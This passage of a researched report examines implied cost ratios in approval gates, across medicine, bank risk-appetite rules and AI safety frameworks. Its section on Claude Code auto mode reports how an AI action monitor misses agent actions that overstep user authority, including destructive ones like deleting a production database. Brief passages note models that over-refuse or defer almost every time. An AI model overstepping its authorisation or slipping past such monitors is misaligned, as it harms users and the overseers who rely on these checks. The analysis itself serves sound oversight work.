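Calculating the implied ratio, R, from error rates also requires the base rate, the share of submissions that are unsafe in actual use. This can't be estimated from a test set with a fixed number of unsafe examples. For rare harms, R is almost inversely proportional to the base rate, so an auditor who assumes that 1 in 1,000 submissions is unsafe when the true rate is 1 in 500 will overstate R by a factor of about two.

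Finally, the firm must have chosen the setting to reduce its losses. A team may have copied its cutoff from another gate or fitted it to the number of available reviewers, as the Philadelphia probation department did. Other gates work to an error budget. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes a gate judged by the share of the items it lets through that are in fact unsafe. A fixed cap on this share can imply different cost ratios for different batches. Suppose the cap is 1%:

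- In a batch of 900 features with a 0.5% risk and 100 with a 5% risk, the gate can approve everything, because the average risk is 0.95%. Approving features with a 5% risk is best only if R is at most 19.
- In a batch of 500 features with a 0.5% risk and 500 with a 2% risk, the gate has to hold half of the riskier ones, which implies an R of 49.

Even a firm that optimises its threshold may miss its target for lack of data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares thresholds calculated from the cost ratio with thresholds fitted to past cases. When a wrong automatic action cost as much as ten reviews, the two methods gave similar results for one model, with losses of 0.248 and 0.234 reviews per item. At a ratio of 100, the fitted threshold did worse on new data for another model, with a loss of 0.90 against 0.59. The fitted threshold allowed 5 wrong actions in 1,000 items and the calculated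 one allowed 1, so the gap is only suggestive. It does show how a few errors can determine where a threshold is set when R is high, and an auditor could mistake their effect for the firm's preference.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the error rates of a gate in commercial use, as released and at one alternative setting. Auto mode checks an AI agent's actions, such as running a command or sending data to another service. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged and can still allow them. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

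| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic has published neither a cost ratio nor a base rate, so this is an independent calculation from its error rates. It assumes that error costs alone drove the choice and that 1 action in 1,000 is overreaching. Adding the second stage lowers the rate of wrongful blocks by 8.1 percentage points and raises the rate of misses by 10.4 points. Using both stages is therefore better than using the first alone only if the cost ratio, R, is below 999 × 8.1 / 10.4, or about 780. Using both is better than having no gate only if R is above about 5, so the published choice is consistent with any ratio from about 5 to 780.

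The upper bound depends on the base rate and the test set. It falls to about 77 if 1 action in 100 is overreaching and rises to about 7,800 if 1 in 10,000 is. With the miss rates for artificial data leaks, it would be about 2,100 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

The small sample adds further uncertainty. The second stage adds about five misses out of 52 actions, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 4% to 21%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound could therefore lie between about 390 and 1,900. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

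Whether a ratio of 780 is high depends on how much harm a wrongful block does. According to Anthropic, it leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 780 of them take six and a half hours. Some overreaching actions would take less time than that to undo, but others, such as deleting a production database, could do far more harm.

The calculation leaves out several things:

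- **Repeated blocks.** After 20 blocks in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user. The first stage alone would reach that limit after about 235 ordinary actions, compared with about 5,000 for both stages. In long sessions, the second stage therefore saves users more than the number of retries suggests, which raises the bound on R.
- **Running costs.** The second stage uses more computing, and Anthropic accepted this expense as well, which lowers the bound slightly.
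- **Severity.** The miss rate counts a trivial overreach and a disaster equally.
- **The real alternatives.** Anthropic tuned the first stage in the knowledge that a second would follow. It may never have considered releasing the first stage alone.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

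#### The comparison with human reviewers

Few people seem to review that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

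Fatigue explains the testers' approvals of dangerous commands better than the low concern about damage that an auditor might infer from them. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, and their values are unlikely to have changed within the hour. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of requests, whereas auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the earlier test. If most of the actions people refuse are safe, manual review makes more errors of both kinds than auto mode, and no cost ratio could make it the better choice.

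The study is limited evidence about real users. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they refused. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But its data from actual use are consistent with the study's result. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

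### Ratios hidden in common metrics

A firm that picks its gate by a standard performance metric adopts the cost ratio built into that metric. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it sets R at 1. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate on the answerable half, with 75% correct compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini ranked first, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the scoring penalized wrong answers more heavily on questions where a mistake would do more harm. Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

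A popular alternative is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a random unsafe case a higher risk score than a random safe one. AUC covers every cutoff, so computing it doesn't require choosing a cost ratio. But the statistician David Hand showed that in effect it uses different cost weights for different classifiers. This is a problem because how bad a harmful launch is compared with a delay should not depend on which model a firm is testing. The weights differ because AUC averages the losses over the cutoffs, with more weight where more of the model's scores lie, and if the model's probabilities are accurate, each cutoff is best for one cost ratio. Most of the weight falls on ratios near 100 for a model that scores most cases near 1%, and on ratios near 4 for one that scores most cases near 20%.

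Flores and colleagues mention other interpretations of AUC. In one, the user randomly picks what share of cases to flag, with every share equally likely. This removes the dependence on the model, but it gives a gate that holds 90% of submissions the same weight as one that holds 10%.

A high AUC is also no evidence that a gate operates at a sensible point on its curve. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had to decide which patients needed emergency care. The language models they studied, including the one reportedly behind the service, all had an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set of cases. The service caught only about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital needlessly. The other models shown caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with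 false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The researchers attribute much of the gap to an unstated preference against needless referrals. That preference cannot explain the whole gap, because the service also caught fewer emergencies than the underlying model's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate.

### Cost curves and decision curves

An auditor can avoid choosing a ratio by plotting a gate's performance at every ratio. Such graphs originated in work on the value of weather forecasts, and machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them.

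One version, the cost curve, combines the base rate π and the cost ratio R on the horizontal axis as πR / (πR + 1 − π). This is the share of the loss that would come from unsafe cases if every case were decided wrongly. Each gate is a straight line from its false-hold rate on the left to its miss rate on the right, and the lowest line at any point is the gate with the lowest expected loss. For auto mode, the line for both stages runs from 0.4% to 17%, and the line for the first stage alone runs from 8.5% to 6.6%. They cross at about 44% on the horizontal axis. Two people who disagree about both the base rate and R can still agree on the gate if their estimates put them on the same side of that point.

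Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which plot a quantity called net benefit. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer after transplants, gives the usual formula:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold probability for treatment. The last factor is 1/R, so each false alarm counts as 1/R of a case caught. For an approval gate, a true positive is an unsafe submission that the gate holds. The table applies the formula to gates A and B and to two baselines, holding everything and approving everything. Of 1,000 submitted features, 30 are unsafe. Gate A holds 25 unsafe features and 60 safe ones, and gate B holds 5 unsafe features and 10 safe ones.

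| R | Gate A | Gate B | Hold everything | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −35 | −5 | −940 | 0 |
| 10 | 19 | 4 | −67 | 0 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 500 | 24.9 | 5.0 | 28.1 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 features, in unsafe features stopped.*

Gate A is the best option for any R from 2.5 to 182. Above 182, the firm would do better to hold everything, and below 2, it would do better to have no gate. Gate B is best only between 2 and 2.5.

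Someone still has to decide which part of a decision curve matters. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* names thresholds of roughly 5% to 30% as the relevant range for diabetes screening, where a doctor might or might not order further tests. These thresholds imply that a missed case is between 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a needless test. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* stops its curve at 35%, the limit in the original study of the tool, and calls for economic evaluation and stakeholders' views on when to intervene.

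Other studies report the widest range of thresholds over which their model beats the baselines. *Development and validation of a prediction model for in-hospital mortality* gives 5% to 78% for deaths among intensive-care patients, although it concedes that doctors rarely use such high thresholds. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, which covers patients with ulcerative colitis, gives 6% to 90%. A 90% threshold implies that a needless intervention is nine times as bad as a missed case. The same paper says that the curve "circumvents the need to explicitly consider false positives and false negatives". That is mistaken, because each threshold on the horizontal axis implies how bad one is relative to the other.

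Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, state their cost ratio and show results for other ratios. Their system advises when to offer a donated kidney outside the normal waiting-list order because it might otherwise go to waste. They set the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence at 1 and the cost of needlessly bypassing the patients at the top of the list at 0.5. With these costs, a kidney should leave the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is at most two-thirds. At this setting, their most accurate model identified 66.7% of the better-quality hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly diverted 13.7% of the easy ones. They also plot how both figures change with the second cost, so a reader who rejects 0.5 can see the results for another value.

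### When the approver is a language model

Auto mode's classifier is a language model with no numerical threshold for an auditor to read. Its two stages receive the same prompt except for the last instruction, which in the first stage is to "err on the side of blocking". That phrase serves as a loss constant, and an auditor can find the cost ratio it produces only by testing the classifier.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a suitable method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They asked an LLM for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the patient or defer. They then fitted a statistical model of choice to find the costs that best explain the decisions, given the stated probabilities. They also measured how many decisions those costs reproduce, to check whether a single cost ratio describes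 the LLM's behavior.

Fitting the ratio to a model's decisions is more reliable than asking the model for it. In four diagnosis tasks, the models' stated costs matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%. The four models are now old, but the triage study by Yamin and colleagues used the same approach on models from 2026. Those newer models' default ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and changed with the amount of reasoning, so a firm that switches model or setting may also change its implied ratio.

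Evidence is mixed on whether models act on costs stated in the prompt. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely when they could reason first. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. The smallest models without reasoning barely adjusted. Older open models did worse in tests by Liu and colleagues, who worded the costs of missing diabetes in three ways. Only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly to higher costs on both sides. Both were larger models given the original wording, and the same models failed when the researchers reworded it.

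In October 2026 tests reported in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separated models' estimates from their decisions. They gave six small models 200 cases, each with five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing them. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Reasoning step by step reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the models. Stating the costs also changed the models' probabilities by well over ten percentage points in most cases, although the evidence about each case was the same.

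The researchers then replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. A gate built on such a model could return a confident verdict with no sign that nobody had supplied a loss constant. Training raised the figure to between 85% and 99.7%. The best overall system used one trained model to check that both costs were present and another to make the decision.

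In the same month, Lei and colleagues tried a vaguer instruction, asking four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. The results were inconsistent, and simply reminding the models that they could refuse worked better for three of the four.

Escalation needs its own test, because models can use it too rarely or too often. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims that a dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting", but in 21% to 48% of cases they answered "supported" or "refuted". Two of them identified the conflict in about two-thirds of their own errors when Xu asked about it separately. No one has independently checked the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. In the diagnosis tasks, some models deferred almost every time.

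A firm's simplest remedy is to keep the cost ratio out of the prompt. The language model supplies a probability, and ordinary software compares it with a threshold that the firm has set using expert-reviewed cases. The triage study recommends this as one option because a threshold set this way can compensate for consistent errors in the model's probabilities. If the ratio stays in the prompt, the auditor should test several ratios and wordings, including a prompt that omits a cost.

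### What an audit file should hold

AI developers rarely document their internal audits, so there is no standard format to follow. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes recording the model version, probabilities, threshold, policy version and final result for each decision. With these, an auditor can replay a decision and see how another threshold would have changed it. But Chandrasekaran lets each user set the costs of errors, so the record would show which rule the gate applied but not why anyone thought it was right.

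The file should therefore begin with the stated constants: C_FA, C_FH and the cost of a review, with their units, the harms they cover and the date. Each should be split into the expected amount of harm and the value placed on it. The file should also name an owner who can change the constants and has to explain them. It should show the implied ratio next to the stated one. If the firm states a ratio of 50 but the gate behaves as if R were 10, the owner has to correct the gate, the probabilities or the statement.

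R and the base rate are always uncertain, so the file should include a sensitivity grid, a table showing which option is best for each combination of plausible values. This one uses auto mode's published error rates for ordinary and overreaching actions and counts only losses from errors.

| Share of actions that overreach | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Both stages | First stage alone | First stage alone | Block everything |
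| 1 in 1,000 | Both stages | Both stages | First stage alone | First stage alone |
| 1 in 10,000 | No gate | Both stages | Both stages | First stage alone |

A grid shows which uncertainties are worth resolving. If everyone agrees that R is about 100, it matters a great deal whether 1 action in 100 or 1 in 1,000 overreaches, but not whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Lei and colleagues did a similar check on their ranking of language models, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and set the penalty for a needless refusal at 2. The ranking hardly changed for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards.

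The last item is a record of overrides that lists who made each one, the gate's estimate at the time and what happened afterwards. Overrides can change the effective ratio while the stated one stays the same. Suppose a gate with a 2% threshold holds 50 features with estimated risks between 2% and 5%, and managers release 45 of them. The firm is acting as if its threshold were about 5% and R about 19. Standing exceptions belong in the record too. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions, the checks' error rates did not affect users' risk.

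## Risk appetite statements and what financial regulators require of them

Few firms state a cost ratio, but regulators expect large banks to state a risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk a firm is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Meta uses the same term for RADAR's thresholds, but in banking it has a formal definition, and the board has to approve a written statement that supervisors may ask to see. The figures in these statements mostly measure risk to the bank's own finances, and they rarely determine a cost ratio.

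### Appetite, tolerance, limit and impact tolerance

A hypothetical bank lets a model approve $10,000 consumer loans. A false approval is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false hold is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. The figures below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most risk the bank could take before it broke capital rules or failed to meet its obligations | $60 million a year in losses on consumer loans |
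| Risk appetite | The amount and kinds of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity | "A moderate appetite for consumer credit risk", with losses of up to $25 million a year |
| Risk tolerance | A specified level of risk that the bank must not exceed | At most 4% of consumer loans in default |
| Risk limit | The part of the appetite that the bank allocates to one business line or type of risk | At most $10 million a year in expected losses on loans the model approves |
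| Impact tolerance | The most disruption to a service that the bank considers tolerable, given the harm to customers and markets | Payments of approved loans may stop for at most two days |

This section takes its meanings of capacity, appetite and limit from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, avoids the term "risk tolerance" because authors use it slightly differently. Other regulators use the term. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, tells insurers to include "risk tolerance limits" in their statements, meaning limits on the amount of each risk. A code for lenders in Better Regulation's *Risk Appetite* (2015) suggests a "range of tolerance for bad debts", so a tolerance can be a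 range as well as a ceiling.

A loss constant is the loss assigned to one mistake, which makes it different from all of these terms. A risk limit, for example, caps the total loss from many decisions.

### From a board's sentence to a cost ratio

Suppose the board writes, "We have a moderate appetite for consumer credit risk and will keep expected losses on automated loans to $10 million a year." An engineer cannot turn "moderate" into a number. To use the dollar limit, the engineer needs to know who applies for the loans and the average loss on a default. If the average loss is $5,000, the limit allows 2,000 expected defaults a year.

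| Applicants | Probability of default | Expected defaults if all get loans | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 600 |
| 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 6% | 600 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The bank can lend to the first three groups and must refuse the fourth. Under the threshold formula, this policy fits any cost ratio R from about 5.7 to 15.7. If twice as many people apply the next year, in the same proportions, the limit covers only the 1% group and half of the 4% group. The bank then lends to only some people with a 4% risk, which implies an R of 24. The implied R has risen even though the board's sentence is the same and nobody has come to think that a default is worse.

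The sentence also omits the cost of refusing good customers. If each repaid loan earns $500, R based on the bank's finances is $5,000 / $500, or 10, and the threshold is 9.1%. In the first year, a gate with this threshold approves loans to the same three groups and reaches the limit exactly. In the second year, it would lose $20 million.

To stay within the limit in the second year, the bank has to act as if each default cost $12,000. A loan with a 4% risk of default then has an expected loss of $480, equal to its expected profit (96% of $500). The limit therefore works like a $7,000 surcharge on every default. This surcharge, which economists call a shadow price, reflects the scarcity of room under the limit, so the bank should record it separately from the $5,000, as with the caseload limit in Philadelphia.

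Even with these figures, the engineer would have to settle several matters the bank's board left open. The Financial Stability Board wants statements to cover stressed conditions as well as normal ones. If the $10 million limit has to hold in a recession that doubles every default rate, the bank can lend to only half of the 4% group even in the first year. Somebody also has to divide the bank's overall appetite among its business lines, which the Financial Stability Board says "entails judgement". If car loans received a larger share, the consumer-loan model would need a stricter threshold.

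Finally, the $5,000 is the bank's loss alone, and a statement about the bank's losses gives no basis for setting a dollar figure on harm to borrowers or applicants. If the bank added $3,000 for the harm a default does to the borrower, R would rise to 16 and the threshold would fall to 5.9%, so the 6% group would no longer get loans. If it also counted $300 for the harm to each good applicant it refuses, R would return to 10.

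A board that wanted to set the ratio could instead write, "Treat a default as ten times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, and tell us if expected losses exceed $10 million." Engineers could apply that ratio directly, and the limit would serve as a check on total expected losses. None of the regulatory texts described below requires or recommends such a statement.

### What the rules ask of a statement

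Regulators turned to risk appetite after the 2008 financial crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group (2010), made up of supervisors from ten countries, called on financial firms to define their risk appetite clearly and collect better data on their risks. The Financial Stability Board's principles followed three years later. They are aimed mainly at banks and other institutions whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

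Under the principles, the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer help draft the statement, and the board of directors approves it. The statement should set a maximum for each material risk and contain figures that the firm can turn into limits for its business lines. It should also explain why the firm accepts or avoids risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to its reputation. Supervisors should look for evidence, for example in the minutes of board meetings, that directors did not "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

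The US version is more detailed. In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), these banks should have a written risk appetite statement with quantitative limits that address earnings, capital and liquidity (the ability to meet payments as they fall due). The board or its risk committee should review and approve the statement at least once a year. Risk managers who are independent of the business lines should compare the bank's actual risks with the statement and report to the board at least quarterly. If a unit exceeds a limit, the bank should explain in writing how it will resolve the breach, and those responsible should face consequences.

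Under these standards, banks should use the statement when they approve new or modified products, and the business line that wants to take a risk should not make the final decision on its own limits. The OCC explained in 2014 that independent risk managers would review and approve those limits and might need to act even when nobody had exceeded one. Meta reportedly does nearly the opposite, letting product teams make the final decision on privacy risks. The OCC's standards also prohibit pay arrangements that encourage inappropriate risks.

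#### Guidance on models

Separate guidance covers the models that banks use. In the United States, the main text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models. It advises banks to test whether a model performs as expected, have independent experts challenge it, and keep monitoring it in use. It does not mention risk appetite or any duty of a bank's board.

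Most of this guidance concerns the accuracy of the estimate, p, and very little of it concerns the loss a mistake would cause. The loan model could pass every accuracy test whether the bank set its threshold at 2% or at 20%. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model, so it would not cover a gate consisting only of a checklist.

In *SS1/23* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority sets out five principles for managing model risk and asks banks to treat it as a discipline in its own right. Under the second principle, the board should set a clear appetite for model risk, according to a summary by the consultancy Katalysys, *Implementing Model Risk Management Principles (SS1/23)*. The regulator's *PS6/23* (2023) limits the principles to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

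An appetite for model risk differs from an appetite for credit risk. The bank in the example might accept that 2% of its borrowers will default, which is credit risk, but require engineers to rebuild the model if the actual rate differs from the forecast by more than half a percentage point. That requirement limits errors in p but does not set the cost ratio.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the OCC proposed to loosen these requirements by raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). It also asked whether it should revise the provisions on risk appetite statements or rescind the standards altogether. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August 2026, and the OCC (2026) had not listed the change among its final rules by early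 September.

The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the April 2026 model guidance replaced a framework in place since 2011. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, the kind used in the loan example.

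In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised a rule on when examiners may formally criticise a bank. Examiners are to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The rule also limits how far back examiners look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026) says the rule gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. A poorly documented appetite statement is now less likely to draw formal criticism unless it is connected to a material financial risk.

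The OCC's list of final rules for 2026 also includes one that prohibits regulators from using reputation risk. The Financial Stability Board's principles include reputation among the risks that a risk appetite statement should cover. Harm to customers can become a risk to the bank by damaging its reputation, so the prohibition removes one reason for a US supervisor to ask about such harm.

UK requirements have widened to cover more models. Since April 2026, banks within the scope of SS1/23 have also had to assess their stress-testing models against it, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

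No US or UK banking supervisor appears to require a separate risk appetite for AI. The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies expect each bank to determine the controls for them through its own risk management. The guidance would therefore cover an older statistical model that read loan applications but not a language model doing the same job. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

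The PRA held meetings with 21 firms in October 2025 about applying SS1/23 to AI and machine learning. A machine-written summary, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable*, lists risk appetite among the areas that firms should strengthen. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, has made no new rules for AI but has indicated that it plans to publish guidance on good and bad practice at the end of 2026.

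### Do supervisors leave the level of risk to the firm?

Critics often say that supervisors check whether a statement exists, whether the board approved it and whether staff follow it, but let the firm decide how much risk to take. The texts largely support this. The Financial Stability Board defines appetite as the risk an institution is "willing to assume", and lets institutions decide which risks are material, in discussion with supervisors. In 2023 congressional testimony that the OCC quotes in its proposal, Jeremy Newell said that US bank supervision had become "overwhelmingly focused on examining processes" instead of the risks those processes are supposed to control.

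Capital rules are the clearest counterexample. They require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under the international formula for banks that model their own credit losses, capital must cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. Regulators chose that figure, and a bank's board cannot lower it. The OCC accordingly defines risk appetite as the risk the board and management are willing to take "consistent with" capital, liquidity and other requirements.

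These rules affect the cost ratio but don't set it. Suppose the bank in the example must hold $800 of capital for each loan, at a cost of $80. A repaid loan now earns $420 instead of $500, and a default costs $5,080. R rises from 10 to about 12, and the threshold falls from 9.1% to 7.6%. The bank may still lend to riskier people if it holds enough capital and charges enough interest. Capital rules limit the chance that the bank fails, but they assign no cost to refusing an applicant who would have repaid.

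Enforcement is another exception. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until June 2025 and applied regardless of the board's risk appetite. But it followed years of misconduct, and it limited the size of the whole bank, not the rate of any particular error.

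The OCC may take enforcement action under its heightened standards, even though they are called guidelines. A 2015 commentary in Banking Exchange objected that they were really enforceable rules, adopted in a way that deprived banks of their usual procedural protections.

Supervisors can also influence the level informally. The Financial Stability Board expects chief executives to set an appetite that "aligns with supervisory expectations", and boards to discuss changes in it with supervisors. A bank may therefore choose a more cautious limit than it would alone. These discussions are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

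The criticism therefore needs qualifying. Regulators limit risks to a bank's solvency and punish some kinds of misconduct. Within those limits, the bank decides how many bad loans it will accept to avoid refusing a good one.

### Impact tolerances and harm to customers

UK rules on operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through events such as a cyberattack, start from harm outside the firm. Since March 2022, the PRA and the FCA have required banks and other large financial firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the maximum disruption the service can suffer before the harm becomes unacceptable. Firms must state this tolerance at least partly as a length of time. The FCA considers intolerable harm to customers and risk to the financial system and its markets. The PRA considers the firm's own safety, the protection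 of insurance policyholders and the stability of the financial system.

In the loan example, suppose a software failure stops the bank from paying out loans it has already approved. The bank loses only a little interest, so a week's delay might be well within its risk appetite. But some borrowers have promised the money to a seller and will begin to lose their deposits after two days. The impact tolerance would then be two days, however little the delay costs the bank.

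An impact tolerance also leaves out probability, whereas a risk appetite normally combines how likely a loss is with how large it would be. To set the tolerance, the firm has to assume that the disruption has happened and ask how much of it people can bear, so it cannot justify a long outage by saying that one is unlikely.

These rules set no threshold for approving loans or AI features, but a gate's owner could borrow the idea by limiting how long an unsafe feature stays live. The C_FA of $500,000 for the friend-suggestion feature was based on an unsafe version putting 50 teenagers in contact with predatory strangers. If contacts build up steadily and the firm can reliably withdraw the feature in a fifth of the time, the expected number falls to ten and C_FA to $100,000. R then falls from 50 to 10, and the feature passes with its 4% risk. Using the lower C_FA is justified only if the firm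 has tested that it can find the problem and withdraw the feature that quickly.

Even here, regulators let each firm set the number. They specify whose harm matters, and the firm's board approves the firm's own view of when that harm becomes intolerable.

### Arguments for and against leaving appetite to the board

A bank's directors know more about its business than a regulator does. A limit that suits a lender with millions of small loans could be reckless for one with a few large borrowers. The Financial Stability Board kept its principles general because banks differ in this way, and it warns firms against simply copying their peers or adopting regulatory limits as their own. A uniform threshold could also make every bank refuse the same applicants, including those whose risk a shared model overestimates. If thresholds differ, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses may get a loan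 from another.

Complying with the OCC's standards also takes time, which the agency estimated in 2014 at 3,776 hours a year for each bank. It estimates that its proposal would most plausibly save about $67 million in total, mainly through smaller staffs. It argues that boards could spend the time saved on strategy and the largest risks, and that banks would be freer to try new risk management methods. It also thinks exempt banks would be unlikely to neglect their risks, partly because its other standards and its oversight would remain. These forecasts come from the agency that proposed the change.

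A board does not bear all the losses it accepts. If a very large bank fails, governments may rescue it, so its owners can keep the gains from risky lending while taxpayers cover part of the losses. The stated aim of the programme that produced the Financial Stability Board's principles was to reduce this incentive, known as moral hazard. Capital rules also reduce it, but they do not address harm that leaves the bank solvent.

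Another objection is that the statements may have little effect on decisions. The risk-management writer Norman Marks calls risk appetite a flawed concept that many firms have to use because regulators require it. A board can complete much of the process using words such as "moderate", which fit almost any threshold. The loan example suggests that even a precise dollar limit can fit very different cost ratios. Better wording would solve this problem, and a regulator could ask for it without choosing the ratio.

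Better wording would not change whose losses a risk appetite statement covers. The Financial Stability Board tells firms to consider the interests of their customers, such as depositors and policyholders. But a person the loan model wrongly refuses may never become a customer, and the refusal does not appear in the bank's bad-debt figures. The argument for leaving risk appetite to the board is therefore strongest for losses that fall on the bank's shareholders, who can replace the directors or sell their shares. Refused applicants can do neither, and they are unlikely to see the threshold the bank applied to them.

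## Acceptable risk in AI developers' safety frameworks and in AI law

Safety frameworks are to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, what a risk appetite statement is to a bank. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of these companies promised to publish them. In its framework, a company sets out which catastrophic risks it watches for, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The framework is in effect the rulebook for one large approval gate, which a model must pass before the company may continue training it or release it.

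None of these frameworks appears to state a cost ratio. They describe acceptable risk in other ways, some more specific than others.

### Capability, outcome and risk thresholds

The table's cybersecurity example comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The other examples come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI.

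| Kind of limit | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What the model is able to do | It can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (OpenAI) |
| Outcome threshold | How bad a harm must be to count | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (xAI) |
| Risk threshold | How likely a harm of a given size may be | Less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage (SaferAI's illustration) |
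| Marginal risk | How much risk the model may add to a baseline | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe (Meta) |

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with High capability until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model called Astra, for cybersecurity. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not rule out release.

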